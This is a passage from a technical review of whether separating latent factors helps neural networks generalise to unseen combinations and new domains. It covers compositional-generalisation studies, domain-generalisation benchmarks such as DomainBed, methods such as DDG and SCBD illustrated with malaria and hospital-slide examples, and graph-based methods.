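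The extra spots came from the training images. For a new position, the network's output $D(x,y)$ was close to

$$D(x,y)\;\approx\;D(x,\bar y)+D(\bar x,y),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the training encodings averaged over all positions. The first term combines memorised images that share the new $x$, and the second combines images that share the new $y$. So the network did use the two coordinates separately, but it used them to look up whole images and superpose them.

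To find where the separation broke down, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer responds to small changes in the two coordinates. Let $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ be the squared sizes of the responses to $x$ and $y$, and let $g_{xy}$ be the overlap between them. Their score is

$$1-\frac{|g_{xy}|}{g_{xx}+g_{yy}} .$$

The score is 1 when the two responses are perpendicular and 0.5 when they are identical. It fell gradually with depth, and so did the accuracy of linear probes for $x$ and $y$. The later layers had remixed factors that were perfectly separate at the input.

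The task doesn't require the network to remix the coordinates. In a correct image, moving the spot sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in perpendicular directions, and each coordinate can be computed as a weighted sum of the pixels. Liang and colleagues attribute the remixing to the hole in the training data. The inputs can fill a complete square, but the network has to map them onto a set of images with the middle missing, and its layers warp the representation to do so. The distortion was strongest for the withheld positions.

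There may also be a simpler cause. If no training spot is in the centre, the central pixels are almost dark in every training image, so the network has hardly any examples of when to brighten them. This difficulty is specific to generating images, so an image classifier would not face it in this form.

Two changes fixed the failure. The first gave each value of $x$ and each value of $y$ its own $N\times N$ pattern in the network, and two penalties during training pushed these patterns towards simple structures with few independent components. Each pattern became a stripe across the image. The penalties were essential, because without them the same network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on unseen ones. With both penalties, it could also draw spots in a withheld corner.

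Liang and colleagues' second fix was to add images of stripes to the training data, with a full vertical stripe for each $x$ and a full horizontal stripe for each $y$. This makes $2N$ images, where $N$ is the width of the image. A network trained on stripes alone drew a cross at an unseen position. When some ordinary spots from outside the withheld region were added, it drew proper spots. The number of images needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as $N^3$ for networks trained only on spots, and in proportion to $N$ for networks trained on both stripes and spots. The network can learn from the stripes what each coordinate does by itself, but the stripes also light up pixels in the withheld region, so either effect could explain the improvement.

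This is strong evidence that separated factors are not enough for a decoder to handle unseen combinations, at least in a small artificial task. It is weaker evidence about a classifier that discards the domain variable, because later layers can only combine the factors they receive. If DIVA's semantic code contains no information about tint, tint cannot affect the prediction.

### Separate networks for separate attributes

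In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained over 5,000 models with labels for every relevant factor. They describe a test's difficulty with a *similarity index* $c$, the smallest number of factor values a test image may share with its closest training image.

With three factors (size, shape and colour), a test with $c=2$ might withhold only small blue cubes. Training would still include small red cubes, which match on two factors. A test with $c=1$ would withhold all small cubes, all small blue objects and all blue cubes. The closest match to a small blue cube might then be a small red sphere, which matches only on size. A network that stores size and shape jointly can pass the $c=2$ test, because it has learned from small cubes in other colours, but it should fail the $c=1$ test. At $c=0$, some test values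 never occur in training.

No model handled $c=0$ properly on any of the six image datasets, while almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations. In between, accuracy usually rose with $c$. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most models were almost perfect at $c=2$ and above but did poorly at $c=1$. Pretrained networks generally did worse than networks trained from scratch, and training for up to 240 times as many steps didn't change the overall results. Two studies can therefore disagree about unseen combinations simply because they used different values of $c$.

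Models with a completely separate sub-network for each factor did best, beating the best ordinary architecture by 21 percentage points on average, but each additional factor requires another full network. Camposampiero and colleagues then designed *attribute-invariant networks*, which keep only the first layer and the final classifier separate for each factor and share everything in between. An error in predicting colour therefore never changes the first layer used for shape. Attribute-invariant networks based on ResNet-18, a standard image network, scored 23.4 points higher on average than the ordinary ResNet-18. The table shows four of the six collections. A prediction counts as correct only if every factor is right.

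| Collection | Ordinary network | Attribute-invariant network | Fully separate sub-networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (abstract puzzles) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR (rendered solids) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Extra parameters | none | 6.4–16% | 300–600% |

The attribute-invariant networks add few parameters, so their gain is unlikely to come from their size. The gain is uneven, and I-RAVEN alone accounts for more than a third of the average gain. Even fully separate sub-networks got between a quarter and a half of these test images wrong, so separating the computation was not enough. A sub-network that predicts only shape can still rely on colour if shape and colour are correlated in training.

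The gains in the table come from stopping several prediction tasks from interfering with one another. In the malaria problem, the clinic wants only a diagnosis, so there is no such interference to remove, and a separate sub-network trained only on the diagnosis is just an ordinary classifier.

### What must be true of a model that succeeds

The studies so far test whether separation is sufficient for generalising to unseen combinations, while *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) examines what is necessary. It considers a fixed encoder with a linear classifier for each factor and sets three requirements. The classifiers must be able to represent every combination. They must classify all combinations correctly after training on only some. Retraining on a different permitted set of combinations must leave the predicted probabilities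 unchanged.

For factors with two values each, the paper proves that the code must then be a sum of one vector per factor,

$$z=u_{\text{parasite}}+u_{\text{tint}},$$

and that the change in $z$ from one factor must be perpendicular to the change from any other. It also proves the converse, that a code with this structure is sufficient under the same training.

A small example shows why the angle between the infection and stain directions matters. Suppose pale uninfected cells lie at $(0,0)$, pale infected cells lie at $(1,0)$, and dark stain shifts both kinds of cell by $(-0.6,\,1)$. Dark infected cells, which are missing from training, then lie at $(0.4,\,1)$. Gradient descent on the usual classification loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. For the three training groups, that boundary classifies cells as infected when their first coordinate is above 0.5, so it misclassifies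 every dark infected cell. If dark stain shifted cells by $(0,1)$ instead, the missing cells would lie at $(1,1)$ and the same boundary would classify them correctly.

A smaller tilt, such as $(-0.3,\,1)$, would still give the right answer whichever of the four groups was missing. The directions therefore need to be perpendicular to meet the third requirement, that probabilities never change with the training set, but not to give correct answers. This requirement is an idealisation, and the paper suggests relaxing it in future work.

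The theorem also doesn't require each factor to have its own coordinates, since a rotated code still meets both conditions. So the result supports the claim that recombination with a linear classifier may need factors to have separate directions but doesn't need a high disentanglement score. This claim is weaker than the one in the 2012 review.

Large pretrained models partly have this structure. The paper examined image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, using linear classifiers trained on a tenth of the combinations. A sum of one vector per factor explained roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the code. Models in which the sum explained more of the variation were more accurate on unseen combinations. As with the vision transformers discussed earlier, better pretraining could explain both the closer fit and the higher accuracy.

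In *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a clearer case of recombination improving while the disentanglement score fell. They modified several disentangling autoencoders to store each factor as a vector instead of a single number. For one method, β-TCVAE, the DCI score on Shapes3D fell from 0.65 to 0.31, while accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 47% to 98%. They withheld a random 90% of the images, which is easier than withholding a whole range, and the longer codes could hold more information. Even so, the result shows that a model can handle unseen combinations almost perfectly without a high disentanglement score.

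Results on photographs are similar. *FlowComposer* (He, Li and Chen, 2026) is a method for recognising new pairs of an attribute and an object, such as a familiar material on a familiar type of shoe. It starts from CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space, and learns *flows* that move an image's code towards the matching text. One flow handles attributes, another handles objects, and a small network combines them. The table shows the best accuracy on unseen pairs in two collections.

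| Version | MIT-States | UT-Zappos (shoes) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, without flows | 52.5% | 73.4% |
| One flow for whole pairs | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Attribute, object and pair flows | 48.7% | 60.6% |
| Attribute and object flows, combined (FlowComposer) | 53.2% | 74.9% |

All three versions with flows had similar accuracy on familiar pairs. Learning whole pairs reduced accuracy on new ones, presumably because the flow fitted the pairs in the training set. Separate flows improved on the starting model by only 0.7 and 1.5 points, but that model already had separate branches for attributes and objects. Some attribute information leaks into the object branch, and some object information into the attribute branch. He and colleagues used this leaked information as an additional training signal, which slightly improved the overall balance between familiar and unseen pairs. Handling attributes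 and objects separately was useful here, but the features evidently did not need to be cleanly separated.

### Conditions that make recombination work

Separating the factors is sufficient only if the encoder does so in unseen images as well as training images. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* tests the case of perfect separation by replacing the learned code with the true factors, reordered and with some signs flipped. Given this code, a small network predicted the true factors almost perfectly in the withheld images ($R^2$ of at least 0.99). The converse theorem about perpendicular directions also assumes that the factors are separated in unseen combinations. Neither result shows that an encoder can achieve this separation, which is the step where Montero and colleagues found the failure.

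Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, prove that an autoencoder can get this right for images of several objects. Each object has its own block of the code, called a slot. Training must include every possible state of each object but not every combination of objects, and the included combinations must form a region without gaps or dents. The guarantee then has three parts:

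1. Each pixel depends on at most one object at a time. A decoder with the same property then recovers the separate objects from the training images.
2. The decoder draws each slot separately and adds the results. An object's appearance therefore doesn't depend on the others, and the decoder also draws new combinations correctly.
3. The encoder learns to invert the decoder on new combinations. To arrange this, one recombines slots from different training images into a code $z'$, decodes it, encodes the result and penalises any difference from $z'$.

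Without the third part, the decoder can generate a new combination correctly while the encoder encodes the resulting image incorrectly. Ordinary reconstruction training never tests the encoder on such images. This may be why high disentanglement scores on the training combinations helped the encoders so little in the earlier experiments.

The assumptions fit separate objects much better than properties of one object. A parasite and its stain share pixels, which violates the first assumption. The bright spot in Liang and colleagues' experiment violates the second, because its brightness at each pixel is the product of a horizontal and a vertical profile. Adding the profiles instead gives a cross, which is what their network drew after training only on stripes.

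Another sufficient condition comes from learning many tasks at once. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) studies networks with a layer divided into groups of units, where only the most active unit in each group passes on a signal. The result assumes that the hidden factors are categories, that the input preserves all information about them, and that the layer has one group per factor and one unit per category. If the network solves enough different linear tasks perfectly, each group must represent exactly one factor.

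In a simulation with five factors, classifiers were trained on a new task and tested on a pair of values that had never occurred together in their training data. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on the winner-take-all code reached 0.987 with 100 examples, while one trained on the raw input reached 0.917 with 4,400. On coloured dSprites images, the classifier using the code scored above 0.999 and the one using the raw input scored 0.938.

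The comparison favours the winner-take-all code because its network had already trained on 50 other tasks. A fairer comparison would have used a network with an ordinary layer trained on the same 50 tasks. Training was also unreliable, with only three of five runs on dSprites separating the factors perfectly. The theorem requires at least as many tasks as there are categories across all the factors, although in practice 20 tasks were sometimes enough for 25 categories. A malaria dataset labelled only with the diagnosis provides one task.

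## Do separating methods beat ordinary training on image benchmarks?

Tests on real images usually measure accuracy in a domain that was missing from training, which is also what matters in a clinic. They rarely measure separation itself, because nobody has recorded the factors behind most photographs and medical slides. Researchers usually hold out each domain in turn, train on the others and average the results. Whether a separating method beats ordinary training depends heavily on how they tune both.

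### Choosing settings without the test domain

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the weight on a penalty. Normally one picks whatever works best on validation images that resemble the test images, but a hospital that has not yet joined supplies no such images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They compare three rules:

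1. Set aside some images from each training domain and choose the model that is most accurate on them. This assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
2. Leave out each training domain in turn, choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains, and retrain on all of them. This assumes that the old and new domains come from one population of domains.
3. Choose the model that is most accurate on labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, but it indicates how much better selection could help.

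The third rule can also favour a method whose accuracy varies more across settings, even if it generalises no better on average. Suppose two methods have the same average accuracy in the new domain, but the standard deviation across settings is one point for the first and two points for the second. If the accuracies follow a Gaussian, the best of 20 settings lies about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Choosing on the test domain then adds about 1.9 points to the first method's accuracy and 3.7 to the second's. A method with an extra penalty to tune may well vary more.

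Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testbed, DomainBed, compares ordinary training with eight rivals on seven collections of images. The rivals include invariant risk minimisation (IRM); DANN, which uses a domain adversary like the one in DSR; and CORAL and MMD, which penalise differences between the domains' feature distributions. Every method gets 20 random settings per test domain. The researchers ran the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

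| How they chose the settings | Ordinary training, average | Best rival, average | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No other method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. MMD's small leads come entirely from Colored MNIST, a digit dataset in which colour predicts the label but the relation between them changes across domains. Without it, MMD does slightly worse than ordinary training.

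Results on Colored MNIST also depend heavily on how settings are chosen. IRM beat ordinary training by almost 12 points when labels from the test domain guided the choice. Its lead was only about two points when each training domain was held out in turn for validation, and it had no lead under ordinary validation on the training domains. The candidates included much better models, but accuracy in the training domains did not identify them.

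Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of their baseline to a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training images. The baseline reached 98.0% accuracy on those digits, compared with the 97.2% published for DIVA, which was trained on a much smaller set. They add that the same techniques might also improve the competing methods.

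DomainBed is better evidence about discarding domain information than about separating it. None of the eight alternatives to ordinary training divides its latent representation into blocks and reserves one for the domain, so the study does not show whether a model that does this would perform better.

### DDG: separation as a constraint

DDG, or Disentanglement-constrained Domain Generalization, does divide the code. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization*, give it a semantic encoder $f_s$, a variation encoder $f_v$ and a decoder $D$. It needs no domain labels, because "variation" includes differences within a domain as well as between domains. Training solves

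$$
\min_{f_s}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_s(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(x,\;D(f_s(x),f_v(\tilde x))\big)\le\gamma ,
$$

where $\tilde x$ is another training image, $d$ is a distance between images and $\gamma$ is a tolerance. The decoder thus has to rebuild $x$ from its own semantic code and another image's variation code.

When the reconstruction error exceeds $\gamma$, DDG adds the excess, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the label loss. The algorithm alternates between improving the networks and raising $\lambda$ in proportion to the remaining excess. Users don't have to choose a fixed balance between the two losses, but they still have to choose $\gamma$ and how fast $\lambda$ grows. The accompanying theorem bounds how far the trained solution can fall short of the ideal constrained one, but it does not bound the error in a new domain.

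A strict constraint has the drawback of forcing some variation into the semantic code. Suppose $x$ is a dark blood cell and $\tilde x$ a pale one. The pale cell's variation code contains no information about the tint of $x$, so the semantic code must include it. Two images with the same semantic code can differ by at most $2\gamma$, because one decoded image must lie within $\gamma$ of both. A larger tolerance $\gamma$ therefore allows the semantic code to leave out more variation.

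Zhang and colleagues show convincing pictures in which swapping variation codes changes a dog's colour or background but leaves the dog recognisable. However, they made these pictures with a more elaborate decoder and two further training terms. One term rewards realistic images. For the other, the model swaps two images' variation codes, encodes the results, swaps the codes back and is penalised for any difference from the originals. The pictures are therefore weak evidence about the simpler model behind most of the accuracy figures.

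DDG can also use its decoder to augment the training data. It combines one image's semantic code with another's variation code, then trains on the result with the first image's label. The tests below include VLCS, which combines photographs from four sources, and Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in breast-tissue slides from five hospitals.

| Method | Rotated digits | Camelyon17 | PACS | VLCS |
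|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 95.6% | 87.2% | 77.8% |
| DDG | 98.4% | 96.6% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| DDG with generated images | 98.4% | 96.9% | 89.3% | 80.7% |

DDG beat ordinary training on all four benchmarks. On PACS, the improvement was largest for sketches, at almost four points. On VLCS, most of the improvement came from one of the four sources. An adversarial method that compares domains within each class scored 80.2% on VLCS, slightly more than DDG without generated images.

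These results come from only two repetitions, and Zhang and colleagues chose every method's settings using images from the test domain. In DomainBed, choosing settings this way raised ordinary training's accuracy on PACS from 85.7% to 87.1%, nearly as much as DDG's gain on PACS. The difference can be larger for a single style. On cartoons, ordinary training scored 78.0% in DomainBed when settings were chosen on the training domains, and 82.8% in the DDG experiments. That difference is almost five points, while CSG's lead on cartoons is nearly seven. Test-domain selection is unlikely to explain all of DDG's advantage, since ordinary training benefited from it too, but it makes a gain of one or two points hard to interpret.

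Extra parameters are a less likely explanation, because only the semantic encoder makes predictions and its architecture matches the baseline's. Augmentation isn't the main source either, since generated images added at most 0.7 points. That leaves the combination of two encoders with a reconstruction task. Reconstruction might help by itself, perhaps by discouraging the encoder from depending on a few convenient features. The LaCIM experiments check for this with an undivided model trained on the same reconstruction task, but the DDG experiments include no such model.

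### SCBD: removing the hospital from the semantic code

*Supervised contrastive learning* trains an encoder by comparing images with one another, so that images with the same label get similar codes. Makino, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Block Disentanglement*, build a separating method, SCBD, from such comparisons. It has a semantic code $z_y$ and a domain code $z_d$, both of length 1. For images $i$ and $j$ in a training batch, the probability that $i$ "matches" $j$ is

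$$
P_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)} ,
$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the probabilities favour similar codes. The first loss term makes images with the same diagnosis match in the semantic code. The second makes images from the same hospital match in the domain code. A third term acts against hospital information in the semantic code:

$$
\alpha\,\Big|\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{same hospital}}\log P_{ij}\;-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other hospitals}}\log P_{ij}\Big| .
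$$

If the semantic code were equally similar for images from the same hospital and from other hospitals, nobody could use these similarities to identify the hospital. The term therefore serves the same purpose as an adversary without requiring a second network. As printed, though, it compares sums rather than averages, so a well-mixed code brings it close to zero only if half the other images in the batch come from the same hospital. With three equally common hospitals, it would favour codes in which images from the same hospital are *less* alike than images from different ones, unless the program uses averages.

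Makino and colleagues tested SCBD on Camelyon17 and on a set of coloured digits. In the training data, a digit's colour predicts its label perfectly, with shades of red in one domain and shades of green in the other. All the test digits are white. The table gives accuracy in the new domain.

| Method | Coloured digits | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.8% | 65.8% |
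| Domain adversary (DANN) | 39.0% | 55.2% |
| Group DRO, which gives more weight to domains with large errors | 35.0% | 68.4% |
| Variational autoencoder with two blocks | 52.1% | 52.0% |
| SCBD, $\alpha=0$ | 25.5% | 61.9% |
| SCBD, $\alpha=192$ | 82.9% | 72.7% |

On Camelyon17, accuracy in the new hospital rose steadily as $\alpha$ increased, while accuracy in the familiar hospitals fell by a few points to about 92%. This is what one would expect if the semantic code had contained hospital-specific cues and the penalty had removed some of them. SCBD with $\alpha=0$, which uses contrastive learning alone, did worse than ordinary training.

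The two-block autoencoder resembles DIVA, with one prior that depends on the label and another that depends on the domain, but it has no residual block or auxiliary classifiers. On Camelyon17 it did barely better than chance, and on the digits its accuracy had a standard deviation of 38 points across runs. Makino and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of balancing reconstruction against the KL penalties, which can leave the codes with no information.

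Giving domain information its own code adds little or nothing to SCBD's performance. When Makino and colleagues trained SCBD without the domain code, the results were similar on the digits, and Camelyon17 showed the same trade-off with more variation between runs. This is because reconstruction error trains only the decoder, while the codes stay fixed, and no other term in the objective connects the two encoders. The domain encoder therefore cannot affect what the semantic encoder learns, except by influencing which saved version of the model the researchers keep. SCBD's gain of nearly 11 points over its own version with $\alpha=0$ comes from discarding hospital information.

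It is also unclear how much information about the hospital SCBD discards. The penalty acts on $z_y$, but the classifier in these tests uses an earlier layer of the network, where some of that information could remain.

**Choosing the strength of the penalty.** Accuracy in the familiar hospitals is highest at $\alpha=0$, so ordinary validation would choose the version that scores 61.9% and does worse than the baseline. Makino and colleagues acknowledge this and report both ends of the range. They tuned the rival methods, including the penalty weights of DANN and CORAL, on familiar domains. That rule would have set SCBD's penalty to zero, so it may also have chosen weak penalties for its rivals. A fairer comparison would also show each rival's accuracy at a strong penalty. A clinic with data from several hospitals could try choosing $\alpha$ by leaving out one hospital at a time, though in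 DomainBed that rule did worse than ordinary validation on average.

SCBD did not help on PACS or VLCS. With $\alpha=0$ it averaged 83.9% on PACS, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training, and raising $\alpha$ produced no trade-off between familiar and new domains. Makino and colleagues had expected this, because models that do better in the familiar domains of these datasets also tend to do better in the new one. They recommend training many ordinary models with different settings before using SCBD, to check whether models that are more accurate in familiar domains tend to be less accurate in new ones.

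Ordinary training averaged 95.6% on Camelyon17 in the DDG experiments and 65.8% in the SCBD experiments. This gap of nearly 30 points is far larger than the gain either paper reports for its own method. For DDG, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, tested on each of the five hospitals in turn and selected models using the test hospital, whereas most of the baselines in the SCBD paper came from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

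### Nineteen methods under three kinds of shift

Papers that introduce a method usually test it in a few favourable settings. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, instead compared 19 existing methods and trained more than 85,000 models. They used four collections of simulated or studio images, Camelyon17, and iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. In each they picked one attribute as the label and another as a nuisance, then created three shifts:

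| Shift | Training data | Best methods overall |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Label and nuisance are correlated | CycleGAN, which learns to change the nuisance in an image |
| Low-data drift | Some nuisance values are rare | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Unseen data | Some nuisance values are absent | Pretraining on ImageNet; standard augmentation |

Wiles and colleagues group the β-VAE with pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under "representation learning", so a high rank for that category doesn't show whether disentanglement helps. Pretraining was among the best methods under two of the shifts and often helped under the third. The β-VAE improved results little, if at all. But a β-VAE receives no labels and has no semantic block, so this result is stronger evidence against unsupervised disentanglement than against DDG or SCBD.

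CycleGAN's success is more encouraging for the idea of separation. Given labels for the nuisance attribute, it learns to turn a red square into a blue one without altering the shape, and the classifier then trains on both. This requires the model to treat colour and shape separately, as DDG's augmentation does. CycleGAN uses the separation to create missing combinations of the two instead of deleting part of a code. For blood cells, one could repaint each infected cell in another patient's tint, but the method depends on the quality of the repainting, which could erase the parasite.

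Simple augmentation carries the same risk. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way to remove features, since a classifier trained on randomly coloured copies learns to ignore colour. Wiles and colleagues found random colour changes essential on two of the simulated datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, even though stain colour differs between hospitals. The random changes may not have resembled real staining differences, or colour may also help identify tumours.

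Their conclusion is more optimistic than DomainBed's. Several methods beat ordinary training in some settings, although none was best in all of them. They mostly chose models using validation images from the same distribution as the test images, so the results are again hard to apply to a hospital that has supplied no data.

### Larger pretrained networks

Recent scores are much higher than DomainBed's, and have risen mainly with the size and pretraining of the underlying network. On DomainNet, ordinary training of a ResNet-50 scored 41.2% in DomainBed. The top entry on HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* scores 65.5% with a large version of CLIP. On Terra Incognita, another set of wildlife photographs, CORAL scored 46.4% in DomainBed, slightly less than ordinary training. The top entry on HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* scores 69.6% by combining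 CORAL with a larger, more modern network and another method, UniDG. Because several things changed at once, these scores do not show what CORAL contributes.

Papers on separating methods still report improvements on smaller networks. *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes HSCM, which splits each picture into images of its colour, texture and shape before the network learns anything. To isolate colour, for example, it scrambles the part of the picture's frequency spectrum that carries most of the outline. A classifier then learns how much weight to give the colour, texture and shape images.

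| Test | Best rival | HSCM |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 87.0% | 87.7% |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | 67.1% | 67.8% |

HSCM also trains on 16 kinds of altered image, including changes in brightness, added noise and rotation, so its lead of less than one point may not come from separation. It does not discard colour and texture, so the classifier can still use them.

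These results don't show whether separation would improve a large pretrained model, because DDG, SCBD and HSCM all used ResNets or networks of similar age. A direct test would fine-tune the same large network with and without a separating objective, using the same augmentation and amount of tuning for both. A gain found with a ResNet-50 could disappear in the larger network if pretraining has already made it insensitive to the same variation, or it could persist in domains that pretraining barely covered.

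Pretraining also changes what the test measures. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that older test sets were designed to differ in style from everything in training, whereas datasets collected from the web cover many styles and may contain the test domain. Holding out the sketches in PACS excludes them from fine-tuning, but a network pretrained on web images has probably been trained on thousands of sketches already. High accuracy on the held-out sketches could mean that fine-tuning preserved what the network learned in pretraining, with no generalisation to a new style.

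This matters more to a clinic with an unusual stain, images of which may be rare on the web, than to someone classifying sketches. In Wiles and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on ImageNet helped greatly on the simulated datasets but not consistently on Camelyon17 or the wildlife photographs. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the researcher Olawale Salaudeen likewise disputes the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in practice.

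### Do the benchmarks penalise spurious features?

A benchmark can show the value of removing spurious features only if those features reduce accuracy in the test domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks do not meet this condition. Across models, higher accuracy in the familiar domains usually goes with higher accuracy in the new one, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. If the more accurate models were better because they relied on features that are misleading in the new domain, they should do worse there. The researchers conclude that ordinary training does so well partly because these benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are meant to test.

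In the earlier example with two cues, the domain cue was still the more useful one after its agreement with the label fell from 90% to 80%. If a benchmark contains only shifts of that size, models that use such a cue do better in both the training and test domains. *Spawrious* (2023) makes the related point that DomainBed's datasets, apart from Colored MNIST, test new domains but do not target spurious correlations.

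An average can hide harmful reversals, so ordinary training is not necessarily the sensible choice, even if such reversals are rare in photographs from many sources and the benchmarks are therefore realistic. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of widely used test sets that found groups of images on which accuracy on the line does not hold. The images in each group also had something recognisable in common, which makes it less likely that the search found the groups by chance. A hospital whose patients came mostly from such a group would experience the failure that the average concealed.

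Higher accuracy in familiar domains can also go with lower accuracy in new ones when training labels contain errors. On Colored MNIST, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the two rose together when few labels were wrong but moved in opposite directions when many were. On satellite images, wrong labels reversed the relation only if the models trained long enough to fit every label, including the wrong ones. Diagnoses contain errors too, so a clinic might make its model less dependent on spurious features by correcting labels or shortening training before it tries a separating method.

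On benchmarks with strong spurious correlations, it is possible to improve substantially on ordinary training, but removing domain information is not a reliable way to do so. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared adaptation methods on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds (photographs of birds whose backgrounds predict their type) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces). Some of the existing methods did worse than ordinary training. According to the paper, this is because methods such as DANN can match the backgrounds of two domains instead of the birds. The paper's own method, which does not try to make the domains look alike, beat ordinary training by 39 points on Waterbirds and almost 50 on CelebA.

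Removing a known cue may also help less as the amount of data grows. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) trained models on Colored MNIST, including one on grey images as an ideal case without colour.

| Method | 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| Adversary that removes colour | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| Grey images | 82.0% | 93.0% |

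Removing colour with an adversary gained 5.5 points with 500 images and 1.5 with 2,000. The paper suggests that such methods work better on simple cues that change sharply between domains, such as colour, than on the subtle, many-sided differences in most of DomainBed's datasets.

A theorem in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* gives one reason ordinary training can catch up. If the training data cover every combination of causal and spurious factors, the best predictor for those data is also optimal in new domains. But the two-cue example showed that coverage is not enough if the spurious factors add information about the label that is missing from the causal factors as they appear in the image. Training on more blood cells from varied patients could therefore replace a separating method if the parasites are clearly visible, but perhaps not if many of them look like specks of dirt.

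## Does separating the variables help on graphs?

A graph is a set of *nodes* with *edges* between some of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a social network, they are users and the links between users. A *graph neural network* (GNN) gives each node $v$ a code and repeatedly updates it from the codes of its neighbours:

$$h_v^{(l)}=\text{combine}\Big(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \text{aggregate}\big\{h_u^{(l-1)}: u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\big\}\Big).$$

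After two such layers, a node's code reflects everything within two steps of it. A classifier can predict a property of one node from that node's code, or a property of the whole graph from the average of all the codes.

Graphs from different sources can differ in their features and in how their nodes are connected. Researchers commonly train on small graphs and test on large ones, or train on molecules with some *scaffolds* (the core structure of a molecule, usually its rings) and test on molecules with others. They also train on one social platform and test on another. In one collection, Weibo has about 174 links per user, Twitter has 27, and a network of academic co-authors has 4.

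One way to separate the variables is to give each node several codes, as DIVA does for each image. Another is to split the graph into a part that determines the label and a part that does not.

### Three codes for each user

DGDA, the method in *Graph Domain Adaptation*, uses three graph encoders to produce semantic, domain and residual codes for each node. As a domain adaptation method, it also trains on unlabelled target graphs. A label classifier uses the semantic codes, and a domain classifier uses the domain codes. A decoder merges the three codes of node $i$ into a vector $g_i$ and computes the probability of an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ as $\sigma(g_i\cdot g_j)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

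DIVA's residual block captures whatever the other two blocks miss, but DGDA trains this block on a specific task. It removes a tenth of the edges at random, adds about as many new ones, and trains a second decoder to identify the changed edges from the residual codes. These edits are meant to imitate the accidental links and gaps in real networks, such as fake followers or people with the same interests who have never met. But random edits may not resemble these accidents, so a block that detects the edits may not detect real noise.

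An entropy penalty is meant to push irrelevant information out of every block. For each coordinate $z$ it adds

$$\sigma(z)\log\sigma(z),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(z)=1/e$, or $z\approx-0.54$. The penalty therefore pulls every coordinate towards the same constant, whatever that coordinate represents. It limits the total information in a block, and the classifiers then have to preserve what they need. Unlike DSR's adversary, it does not target domain information in the semantic code. DIVA's conditional priors are missing too, since all three of DGDA's priors are standard Gaussians.

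The first test measured transfer between film and discussion networks. Each IMDB graph links actors who appeared in the same film, and the label is romance or action. Each Reddit graph links users who replied to one another, and the label is the type of community the thread comes from, either question-and-answer or discussion. DGDA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 78.1 from IMDB to Reddit, against 75.9 for DIVA. In the other direction, DGDA scored 74.7 and DIVA 74.0, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

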